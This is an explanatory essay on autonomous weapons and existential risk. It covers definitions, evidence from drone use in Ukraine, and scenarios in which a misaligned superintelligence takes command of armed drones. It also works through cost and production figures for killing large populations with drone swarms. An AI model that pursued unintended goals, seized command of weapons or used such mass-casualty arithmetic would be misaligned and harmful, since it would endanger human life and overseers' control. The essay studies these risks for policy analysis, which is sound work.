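# Autonomous weapons and existential risk: the weapons alone, and in the hands of a misaligned superintelligence

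## What autonomous weapons are and what counts as an existential risk

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Navies and armies have had a few for decades, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) are making many more possible. Researchers, soldiers and diplomats disagree about how dangerous they are. Part of the disagreement is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. One worry is that large numbers of cheap armed machines could do damage on that scale under ordinary human command. Another is that an AI system far more capable than any weapon could use even these simple machines as its physical force.

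### What makes a weapon autonomous

Much of the public debate uses terms from the US Department of Defense. Under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on these weapons, a system is autonomous if it, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. If an operator has to pick the target, or a specific group of targets, the weapon is only semi-autonomous. As Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains, the distinction therefore depends on whether the operator or the weapon chooses the target. Weapons of either kind may fly, steer and explode by themselves.

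A United Nations group of governmental experts works with a similar definition. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Critics feared that the word "identify" would narrow the scope, presumably because a government could claim that the person who entered the target description had done the identifying. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the group's chair restored the word and addressed the concern by adding a clause under which a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

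None of this is binding yet. The experts marked their consensus as provisional, and Turkey's delegate called the wording descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings, according to the United Nations transcript of a 2026 session. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave the group two years to develop an instrument but left open whether it would have legal force, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that no one can agree on a definition and that weapons lie on a spectrum from full human control to none, much as cruise control takes over only one part of driving.

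A remotely piloted drone has a human operator who decides whether to kill. In an autonomous weapon, an algorithm compares sensor data with a target profile, and the weapon fires on a match. The Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a primer from a non-profit that campaigns on the issue, uses this difference to distinguish the two. A homing missile steers itself, but somebody has already chosen its target. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, trace homing weapons back to the acoustic torpedoes of the Second World War, which steered towards the noise of a ship.

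Close-in guns on warships, a last defence against incoming missiles, are a harder case because they pick their own targets. Maas and colleagues describe them as fully autonomous, and read literally, the definition does cover them. But their job is narrower than that of the weapons people worry about. They stay on the ship, shoot at fast incoming objects, and have a crew beside them that can switch them off.

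### In, on and out of the loop

Another common way to sort weapons is by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and attacking it. With a human in the loop, no attack happens until a person commits to it. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then dives onto its target), flew it largely by hand and gave up control only for the final dive. With a human on the loop, the machine can run the whole cycle while a person watches and can intervene. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drones as working this way. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, as a weapon of this kind, and it can reportedly find, choose and strike targets with no radio link to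 an operator. An older example is the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to hunt enemy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s.

These labels describe how an army uses a weapon as much as how engineers built it. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on each Altius strike. Just Security notes that this puts a human in the loop, although the drone could operate without one. An army could presumably drop that restriction as easily as it adopted it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that competition for speed would eventually push people out of the loop, though he expects the shift to take decades. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved targeting principles in which it expects AI systems to initiate actions while humans monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report that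 NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends so much on how it is used that outsiders often cannot settle a particular case. In 2021, a UN panel reported a drone attack on retreating forces in Libya, which the Future of Life Institute counts as the first documented use of a lethal autonomous weapon. The drone was the Turkish Kargu-2, and analysts who call it autonomous rely on reports that it attacked with no data connection to its operator. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator performs its precision strikes. Without a data link, nobody could have intervened during the attack, but a person could still have chosen the target beforehand.

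### Division by target

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre sorts the weapons by what they attack. He worries most about weapons that attack people. He thinks some of them would count as weapons of mass destruction, by which he means weapons that let one person kill many others with very little support. With guns and tanks, killing more people generally takes more soldiers.

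Aguirre worries less about weapons that target crewed vehicles and military installations, because their targets are more likely to be lawful and any very large damage would fall on an adversary's military. But if these weapons work well, he adds, armies may soon replace the crewed targets with uncrewed ones. That would lead to weapons that target other autonomous weapons, some of which are more worrying than others. Aguirre knows of nobody who wants to ban automatic defences on ships, but a very effective shield against ballistic missiles could upset the balance of nuclear deterrence, and machines that fight machines may react to one another too fast for people to step in.

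Aguirre leaves out cyberweapons and AI that helps commanders with strategy or finding targets. This boundary is sensible for a study of weapons, but it excludes the kind of system that matters most to the worry about a superior AI in command, since that worry is first about whatever does the planning and only then about the weapons.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent loss of control. Extinction is the clearest case, but Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found that few scholars limit the term to it. They describe the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, which classifies risks by scope (how many people a risk affects) and severity (how badly it affects them). Existential risks are at the extreme of both,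 because they affect all or almost all future generations and cause death or a lasting, drastic fall in quality of life. A catastrophe with billions of survivors can therefore be existential if they permanently lose the power to decide their own future, while one that kills hundreds of millions may not be if the rest recover.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a world scale that humanity could survive. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković held that a disaster with 10,000 deaths might not qualify, while one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would. Maas and colleagues set the threshold at one million deaths across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. They admit that any such threshold can be challenged, but they needed one because weapons, unlike asteroids, produce borderline cases with perhaps hundreds of thousands of deaths.

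The gap between a global catastrophic risk and an existential risk is easy to underestimate. A convincing argument that drones could kill a million people would make them a global catastrophic risk by the lower threshold. But a million people is about one in eight thousand of those now alive, so the argument would do little to show that drones could cause extinction.

Vold and Harris also separate direct from indirect causes of extinction. A direct cause has to reach everyone, as a deadly enough toxin would if it spread through the whole atmosphere. An indirect cause destroys what people need to survive. Experts give nuclear war a relatively low probability of ending the species, and if it did, uninhabitable land and years of scarcity would be more likely causes than the explosions. There are no past cases to check such estimates against, so Vold and Harris assess the reasoning without assigning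 probabilities.

### Misalignment and superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning, persuasion, engineering and military strategy. A system that excels only at chess or programming does not qualify. A superintelligence need not have a body or be conscious.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment differs from ordinary error, as when a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank while pursuing the goal its users gave it. It also differs from misuse, as when a drone kills protesters on a dictator's orders, because the drone is doing what its user wants. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* (Cold Takes) that misalignment could arise even where people build and deploy AI with good intentions, and that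 disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead to powerful enough systems and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

The usual argument that an unintended goal could bring a highly capable AI system into conflict with humanity combines two theses that Vold and Harris take from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence and its goals are logically independent, so a highly intelligent system need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones. Whatever a system's goal, it will generally get further with more resources and more ability, and it will get nowhere if someone switches it off. It could therefore come into conflict with people without hating them. Both theses have critics, and together they support only the possibility of such a conflict. That possibility raises the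 question of what part weapons might play.

### The weapons as the danger, and the weapons as instruments

Public debate conflates two claims that require different evidence. The first is that the weapons themselves are the danger. On this view, people would build them in huge numbers, and then a government, a terrorist group or an accident would turn them on a population or start a wider war. The drones in this scenario have no understanding and either do what someone has set them to do or malfunction as other software does. Assessing this claim requires knowing the number and price of the weapons that factories could make, how well people could defend themselves, and how easily a clash between machines could spread.

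The claim about instruments assumes a misaligned superintelligence already in conflict with humanity and concerns how it would use physical force. Armed drones could serve it even if they had little intelligence of their own, because the superintelligence would do the planning. This claim needs more premises. Somebody has to build such a system, the system has to gain command of the weapons, and the weapons have to give it something it could not easily get another way. But the claim does not require drones to rebel. The usual reassurance is that a drone rebellion is unlikely because drones cannot repair themselves, copy themselves or make long-term plans. This does not weaken the claim, since armies are dangerous with rifles, which cannot do these things either.

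The Terminator films have led the public to merge the two claims. Their best-known image is a humanoid robot assassin with a gun and a mind of its own, which puts the weapon and the hostile intelligence in one body. The Future of Life Institute complains that this image makes people place autonomous weapons in the far future, when simple ones already exist. Vold and Harris object that Hollywood's focus on conscious machines that decide to destroy humanity misrepresents scholars' concerns. People with the image in mind are likely to wonder whether military drones might become conscious and revolt, find the idea silly, and drop the whole subject. The plot is sounder than the image because it separates the intelligence from its weapons. An AI system called Skynet, which commands the American nuclear arsenal, starts the war and uses the robots as soldiers.

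The dispute took its present form in July 2015, when AI and robotics researchers published an open letter against a military AI arms race and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Toby Walsh, who helped publish it, wrote in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that more than 2,700 researchers had signed. Critics answered at once, and supporters of a ban replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* that the world had already banned biological weapons and blinding lasers with fair success. In 2017 the short film *Slaughterbots* showed tiny drones that pick out their victims by face. That year Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody had made a clear case that such weapons would raise the total number of deaths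 in war; he only briefly discussed the idea that an advanced AI might seize them. In *On AI weapons* (2019), written as kbog, he again found no compelling reason to oppose them. Aguirre then replied to scepticism he had sensed in the same community, though he had not seen it in writing until readers pointed him to Bogosian's posts. He argued mostly from the danger of the weapons themselves, citing mass killing and the risk of war, but also saw weapons control as valuable practice for governing more powerful AI. In August 2026 a post by Khursheed and Turner focused on the AI systems that militaries are bringing into command.

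## How little intelligence a weapon needs: capability and mission

Whether simple drones could serve as a superior AI's physical force depends partly on how much each drone must be able to do on its own. The steps of a single attack require little ability.

### One attack, step by step

A drone has to reach the right area before it can attack. In Ukraine, jamming often makes this difficult by drowning out control and satellite signals with radio noise. Long-range Ukrainian drones get round this by comparing camera images of roads, rivers and landscape contours with stored satellite pictures, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). People do the difficult planning before the flight. One operator's mission plans run to 15 or 20 pages and cover the flight minute by minute, according to *Ukraine's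 Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Planners usually set more than 1,000 waypoints to route the drone around air defences.

The attack itself begins with sensing. A camera, or an infrared sensor at night, produces a stream of images. Software detects the parts of an image that might be of interest and classifies each one, for example as a person, a truck or a building. Developers train a model to do this using many labelled pictures. Its output is little more than a label and a score for how well the object fits that label. The software does not need to know what a truck is for or why its driver is there. An inflatable tank can therefore fool the software, as it can fool people.

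Tracking means finding the same object again in each new image and estimating where it will be next. To strike, the software steers the drone so that the object stays in view until impact. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that uses one algorithm to follow the target, another to fly the drone, and a neural network to keep redrawing the target's outline. The camera and computer board together cost $50 to $100. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Turchin thought that a drone would need something like a self-driving car's autopilot, which then weighed kilograms and drew about 500 watts. He expected a version on a chip to take at least five to ten years. The Fourth Law had its modules in serial production seven years later, though guiding a drone into a vehicle is a much narrower job than driving a car.

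None of these steps requires the drone to have a model of how the world works, a plan that extends beyond the flight, or goals of its own. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the AI in a drone as a computer that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces accordingly. It does not understand the situation as an operator does. In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin makes a similar argument about the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition that Ukraine uses. He calls its "smart AI" a myth because the drone runs preset algorithms for navigation and recognition. Kuzyakin has an interest in belittling an enemy weapon, but preset algorithms are enough to destroy a truck.

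In many Ukrainian drones, a pilot still has to confirm the target and flip a switch after the software classifies it. The software then tracks the target and does the rest. Removing the pilot's step would make the drone an autonomous weapon. In programming terms, this requires only a rule to attack the first object whose label and score meet certain conditions, but making that rule reliable is far harder. CSIS named immature AI as the main reason full autonomy had not reached the battlefield by early 2025.

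### The settings that make up a mission

A machine's capability is what it is able to do, and its mission is what someone has set it to do. An autonomous weapon's mission is mostly a short list of settings: which class of target to attack, where, for how long, and under what conditions to abort.

Some settings are much harder for a machine to follow than others. A time limit requires only a clock, an area limit requires a way to track the drone's location, and a target class requires a classifier that works in fog and against camouflage. Turchin suggests, as simple restrictions, that drones switch off after ten hours, stay within a defined area and avoid attacking women and children, but the last would require the software to judge age and sex from the air. Calling off an attack because a soldier is surrendering would take still more judgment. Aguirre argues that a weapon can be effective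 long before it can comply with the laws of war, which he thinks may be as hard a problem as human-level AI.

Changing a weapon's settings can make it more or less dangerous without changing the machine. A Ukrainian kit called ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other things. Recognising civilian cars could help a drone avoid them, but it would presumably work just as well for attacking them if somebody put them on the target list.

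The same kind of software is also easy to adapt to different missions. Skydio, an American manufacturer, first built its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes, then adapted it for reconnaissance drones that find military targets in Ukraine. According to a New York Times report excerpted by JL (2026), Ukrainian interceptors use AI to lock onto a target and complete the strike, much as attack drones do, but they target uncrewed Russian Shahed-type attack drones. Aguirre notes that converting a non-lethal autonomous weapon into a lethal one might take little more than running the same software on different hardware.

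### Capability against mission

Since capability and mission can vary separately, there are four combinations.

| | Mission is not lethal | Mission is lethal |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow capability** | A consumer drone that films an athlete | A loitering munition that attacks vehicles in a set area |
| **General capability** | A superintelligence that does scientific research | A superintelligence that directs armed drones |

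The camera drone is nearly harmless. The loitering munition is little more capable, but its mission makes it dangerous to anyone in its search area who fits its target profile. The research system has no lethal mission. A mission is what people have set a system to do, however, and a misaligned superintelligence would pursue something else. If its goals conflicted with what people need, its capability would make it dangerous whatever its developers had asked of it. The table doesn't show this danger because it sorts systems by mission, and by mission alone the research system looks as harmless as the camera drone. The difference between mission and goal hardly matters for a loitering munition, because its software contains nothing that could count as a goal apart from the mission.

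A superintelligence that directs armed drones combines the two dangers. A government could give a very capable system command of its weapons, or a misaligned system could gain command of weapons that nobody meant it to have. Either way, the drones could stay as narrow as they are now. The operator with the 20-page mission plan depends on analysts and intelligence officers to choose the target and the route, and a superintelligence could do that work instead.

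All this relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to ends. A chess program that gets better at chess still has winning as its only goal, and on Bostrom's view a system that got better at everything could likewise keep its original goal. However, a system cannot pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent, so a loitering munition cannot aim to win a war.

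The main philosophical objection to the thesis comes from some people who believe in objective moral truths. They argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise these truths and act on them. Defenders of the thesis reply that it might recognise them and still not be moved to act on them, as a fraudster can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it.

### Why narrow weapons do not rebel

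Turchin argues that a standing army of robots would lower the intelligence needed for mass killing, because an AI system trying to kill most people would no longer have to work out how to build the means. He thinks narrow malicious software would then be enough, such as a program with three instructions: find a human, kill the human, repeat. In his view, this removes the usual opposition between the dangers of drones and superintelligence, since drones could cause a catastrophe without a superintelligence behind them.

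Turchin is right that the program could be short, but that is because people have already built, charged, armed and delivered the robots. The program would also have to get past whatever protects them. One widely used Ukrainian targeting system needs a PIN before each mission, and Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to make it hard to copy. The instruction to "repeat" would also be hard to carry out. By Turchin's own figures, small drones have a battery life of around ten minutes and a range of one or two kilometres, and many attack drones destroy themselves when they strike. A few lines of code could not supply the drones needed to kill most of humanity, however many that would be.

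The same dependence on people makes a rebellion by the weapons themselves unlikely. A drone that turned on its owners would soon run out of power, with nobody to recharge or rearm it. Rebellion would also require an aim that conflicts with the weapon's orders, and the software in a loitering munition only matches images to a target profile and steers towards the match.

Such a weapon can still malfunction. In UNN's article, an expert warns that a drone ordered to fly 200 kilometres by itself could suffer an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. If thousands of drones ran the same faulty software, the error could recur in all of them. But a malfunctioning drone does not conceal the error or plan its next move, and its battery still runs down.

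Longer endurance would make a stray weapon more dangerous without making it rebel against its owners. Turchin imagines solar-powered drones that roam for a long time after their owners have lost them on a battlefield. He compares them to landmines, which go on harming civilians for decades but, unlike the drones, cannot move or search for new victims.

### What onboard autonomy does in the field

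Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, and most of it concerns the last part of the attack. CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, so that one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine. Much of the gain comes from overcoming jamming and pilot error, because a drone that has locked onto its target no longer needs a radio link or a pilot to steer it.

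These figures draw on interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers rather than a controlled trial. A strike could also count as a success without being precise; the drone would probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at its most vulnerable point. More importantly, a person had normally confirmed the target, so the figures are very little evidence of how well software chooses targets.

Later reports give similar rates. *Военните AI дронове на Ерик Шмид постигат 70% успеваемост в Украйна*, an article on the Bulgarian site Dir.bg relaying a New York Times investigation, gives a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent for the Bumblebee, a small attack quadcopter, and a total of more than 80,000 AI-enhanced systems in the war. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one Bumblebee attack on a warehouse in a Russian-held border village. Two pilots had failed with ordinary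 drones, which crashed when jamming cut their links. On the third attempt, a navigator confirmed the target by checking the camera picture against a digital map, the pilot flipped a switch, and the Bumblebee dived. It lost contact near the ground but still hit the wall. VTC News adds that drones under full human control still caused most of the casualties in the war.

A pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting software his unit had tested was still raw and performed badly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on rough ground. Manufacturers told CSIS that a widely used system could strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Both may be right about different software and different terrain, but the pilot, unlike the manufacturers, has no product to sell.

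Reports of robot assaults can also give a false impression of autonomy. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) notes that people steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable operation in December 2024.

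Evidence that software has chosen whom to kill is much weaker. The best-known early case is the disputed Kargu-2 attack in Libya, but it had no confirmed deaths, according to Главком's Ukrainian news report *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*.

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, made a more definite claim. He told New Scientist about a test with ten quadcopters about two years earlier. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) reproduces the account, in which the drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front, switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever they found. As Kokhanovskyy described it, the mission was restricted to an area but not to a class of target. Nobody could abort it, because the drones had no link to an operator.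 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Nobody has published footage of the attack, so the evidence is a manufacturer's word and an inspection after the event. Ukraine did not repeat the test, because its rules require a person to make the final decision to strike.

Some descriptions of the Hornet are hard to reconcile with those rules. AI guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to medium-range ones in 2026, according to the website Trench Art. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian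 targets deep behind front lines*). By September, Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets in three months, and most of the strikes had relied on AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). If no operator confirms the targets, Ukraine is using thousands of autonomous weapons, but neither account makes clear whether one does.

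Russia may be doing something similar. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe AI chose the final target of a small winged drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. The drone was heading for a petrol station but hit a wall. The investigators worked from the wreckage, and they represent one side in the war.

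### When a general-purpose model runs the robot

The argument that a weapon has no aims of its own is strongest for narrow software and weaker for a machine that runs on a foundation model, the kind of large, broadly trained model that powers chatbots. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of a robot told to clean up a spill in the kitchen. The robot has to interpret that particular room, work out what the speaker wants and plan on the spot.

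In a weapon, this would blur the line between capability and mission. An officer can check a target class and an area before launch. But if the order is in ordinary language, such as to secure a village, the model has to interpret who is a threat and when the job is done, and the officer cannot check its interpretation in the same way. Whether the weapon had goals beyond its mission would then depend on how well its training had worked, whereas a loitering munition's software is too simple to have such goals.

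Barez also stresses that the safety of a physical action depends on its context. Tilting a kettle the same way can fill a mug or scald a child's hand. He and his colleagues found that the safeguards developers build into foundation models could fail when the models controlled robots. He therefore wants limits that work even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

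Small drones are some way from carrying a general-purpose model. Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets because the cheap chips on board have little computing power, and Dir.bg mentions language models only as something developers are discussing for voice control. In a war, a general-purpose model seems more likely to run at a headquarters, where it would have enough computing power and could leave the flying to drones with narrow models. Even a robot with a general-purpose model on board would need fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

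### Whether a weapon should be able to refuse

In his 2017 post, Bogosian argued that a machine as good at general reasoning as the soldier it replaced would not fall to a simple hack, and would probably be as sceptical of strange and apparently unlawful orders as a human soldier. He was writing about the far future and warned readers not to picture a calculator with easily accessible buttons, though today's drones are much closer to that.

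The orthogonality thesis also counts against his argument. Skill at reasoning might enable a weapon to recognise an unlawful order, but would not by itself make the weapon refuse it. Its training would also have to instil something like a soldier's respect for the law, and a system that weighs its orders against its own values might refuse lawful orders too. Drawing on his time in the artillery, Bogosian writes that soldiers do not deliberate morally about each killing, but memorise rules of engagement, which he calls an algorithm, and follow orders as long as they are lawful. If he is right, fixed rules might reproduce some of a soldier's restraint without much reasoning.

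Aguirre sees a dilemma in whether a weapon should be able to refuse orders. If it can, it may become impossible to correct or control, but replacing soldiers with weapons that always obey would remove an existing barrier to atrocities, since human soldiers can refuse to take part. He doubts anyone would build a weapon able to disobey a direct order. A commenter on his essay replied that a design dilemma is not a reason to avoid building such weapons, and that critics have to show that designers would resolve it badly enough to make the weapons less ethical than the alternatives. Aguirre answered that the burden of proof falls on whoever creates a new system for killing people.

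The dilemma is milder for narrow weapons, because a machine can block some orders without having the discretion to pursue anything else. One example is a drone that cannot arm without a code or attack outside a fixed area. The external limits that Barez proposes could block orders in the same way for a robot with a general-purpose model. But such locks restrain only people who cannot change them. A government that wanted a massacre could order a few engineers to alter the settings, whereas it would need thousands of human soldiers to cooperate.

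## Whether drone swarms alone could kill most of humanity

If a few engineers could use a whole fleet of drones to attack a population, the death toll would depend far more on the size of the fleet than on how many people were willing to take part. Whether drones alone could kill most of humanity therefore depends largely on how many drones it would take, what they would cost and how many would reach their targets.

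### Turchin's model

Turchin begins with a deliberately oversimplified model that ignores defences and motives. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and assumes that a drone that destroys itself in the attack can kill at most one person. In 2018, small camera drones cost about $30 on Alibaba. Even if every drone killed someone, the drones needed to kill everyone would cost at least $300 billion, and he expects delivery to cost even more than the drones. He judges the sum to be out of reach for both terrorists and superpowers, and concludes that the drones of 2018 posed no global risk.

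To find the price at which drones might become a risk, he estimated the most a superpower would spend on them. He set the ceiling at $100 billion because the largest military projects, such as a new series of American nuclear submarines, cost more than that over several years. That would buy 10 billion drones at $10 each. He then used an economies-of-scale calculator, in which a thousandfold rise in production cuts unit cost sevenfold, or by roughly 18 percent with every doubling. The cheapest drones retailed at $20 and probably cost less than $10 in bulk. A sevenfold cut would lower that to around $1.30, so tens of billions of drones would cost about $100 billion. He thought this might be possible in the 2020s, with more automated factories and new ways of making small parts.

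The thousandfold rise is the weak point. Turchin started from a projection of 67 million consumer drone sales in 2021, doubling every two years. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, so even on that projection the $1.30 drone would arrive around 2041. Maas and colleagues put actual sales far lower, at about 5 million in 2020, with a forecast of 9.6 million for 2030. The $20 drone was also a toy. The camera and computer board that let a Ukrainian drone follow its target cost $50 to $100 alone, though much larger orders would presumably lower that price.

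Turchin then restates the common objections as conditions for drones to become a global risk. The drones would have to cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1, have a range of more than a thousand kilometres, get through defences and outnumber the people those defences protect. Somebody would also have to build an enormous stock of them and release it against civilians, whether in a world war, through a cyberattack or by a mistaken command. Finally, superintelligence would have to arrive several years after good miniature autopilots, so that people had time to build the swarms before something more powerful superseded them.

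Turchin puts the chance of extinction by this route at about 1 percent. He gives no calculation or time period, so the figure is best read as a judgement that several unlikely things would all have to happen. For example, five independent conditions with a 40 percent chance each would give about 1 percent. His conditions are not independent, however. The drones would have to be both very cheap and able to beat defences, and meeting either condition makes the other harder to meet.

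### Aguirre's estimate of $400 a death

Aguirre first asks how cheaply drones could kill as many people as one nuclear weapon. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he assumes that mass production could bring the price of an anti-personnel drone down to $100, that half of the drones succeed, and that delivery doubles the cost. Each death then takes two drones at $200 each, or $400. A hundred thousand deaths would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million.

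Aguirre compares this with nuclear warheads, which cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars each, after billions in development. By one estimate, a 100-kiloton explosion over downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. On these figures, drones would be about as cost-effective as nuclear weapons and much cheaper to develop. He also expects drones to improve with technology in a way that nuclear weapons no longer do, and thinks a major military could have such a weapon within a few years.

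If his assumptions hold at larger scales, one million deaths (the threshold that Maas and colleagues use for a global catastrophe) would take 2 million drones and $400 million. Killing all 8.2 billion people now alive would take 16.4 billion drones and about $3.3 trillion.

World military spending was $2.887 trillion in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). At that rate, the world's armed forces spend $400 million in little more than an hour, but would need nearly 14 months to spend $3.3 trillion. The combined budgets of the three largest spenders, the United States, China and Russia, would take more than two years to reach that total. $3.3 trillion is also over thirty times the ceiling that Turchin set for a superpower.

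### Production then and now

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke doubted that factories could supply such numbers. They relied on a 2019 Janes estimate that buyers worldwide would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Civilian production was much larger, so they conceded that an attack killing around a million people might become possible if all commercial supply chains switched to weapons. They did not think this realistic for the next decade or so.

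The war in Ukraine has made their figures obsolete. By January 2026 Russia was making 404 Shahed-type long-range drones a day, according to the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, in Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine’s top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production* (2026). If he is right, Russia alone makes as many attack drones in five days as the estimate gave for the whole world over ten years.

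Most of the new output is FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Ukraine made 800,000 drones of all kinds in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. For 2026, the defence ministry planned to make 7 million, while independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* expected 5 or 6 million. In July, Zelenskyy said that Ukraine makes 10 million a year and will make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

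Part of the disagreement probably comes from confusing production capacity with actual production. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts Ukraine's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. But Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025) reports that the armed forces expected to receive only 3 million in 2025.

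Russian output is harder to establish because the available estimates come from Ukraine. Syrskyi, citing military intelligence, said that Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 (Romanenko, 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). According to RBC-Ukraine, that would be 3 million more than in 2025, which implies a 2025 total of a little over 4 million. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* also cites Ukrainian intelligence but gives only 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year.

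China makes about 2 million drones a year, the vast majority of them civilian, according to TechRadar. This looks low, since consumers already bought 5 million drones in 2020 and Chinese companies dominate that market. The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Euromaidan Press.

The highest 2026 figures for each country add up to about 19 million drones a year, and the lowest to about 8 million. The table below uses the higher total and Aguirre's assumptions. For comparison, it includes the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki (at least 214,000) and the deaths that the American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have caused in the targeted countries (285 million, according to an estimate that Maas and colleagues cite).

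| Deaths | Drones | Cost | Time to make the drones | Time for world military spending to reach the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | 4 days | 7 minutes |
| 214,000 (Hiroshima and Nagasaki) | 428,000 | $86 million | 8 days | 16 minutes |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | 5 weeks | 73 minutes |
| 285 million (1962 war plan) | 570 million | $114 billion | 29 years | 2 weeks |
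| 8.2 billion | 16.4 billion | $3.3 trillion | about 850 years | 14 months |

The argument from production does not hold at one million deaths because, on Aguirre's assumptions, a fifth of the drones that Zelenskyy claims for a single year would be enough to kill that many people.

Industrial limits are still an obstacle to killing 8.2 billion people with drones, but making enough of them could take far less than 850 years. Ukraine has roughly doubled its output every year since 2023. If the four countries doubled their combined output every year, they would have made 16.4 billion drones in less than ten years. At $100 each, 19 million drones would cost about $2 billion, less than a thousandth of world military spending, so money is not what limits production at present. Maas and colleagues noted that in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing "super swarms" of up to a million drones, and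 that the prospect of war between major powers could change industrial limits quickly.

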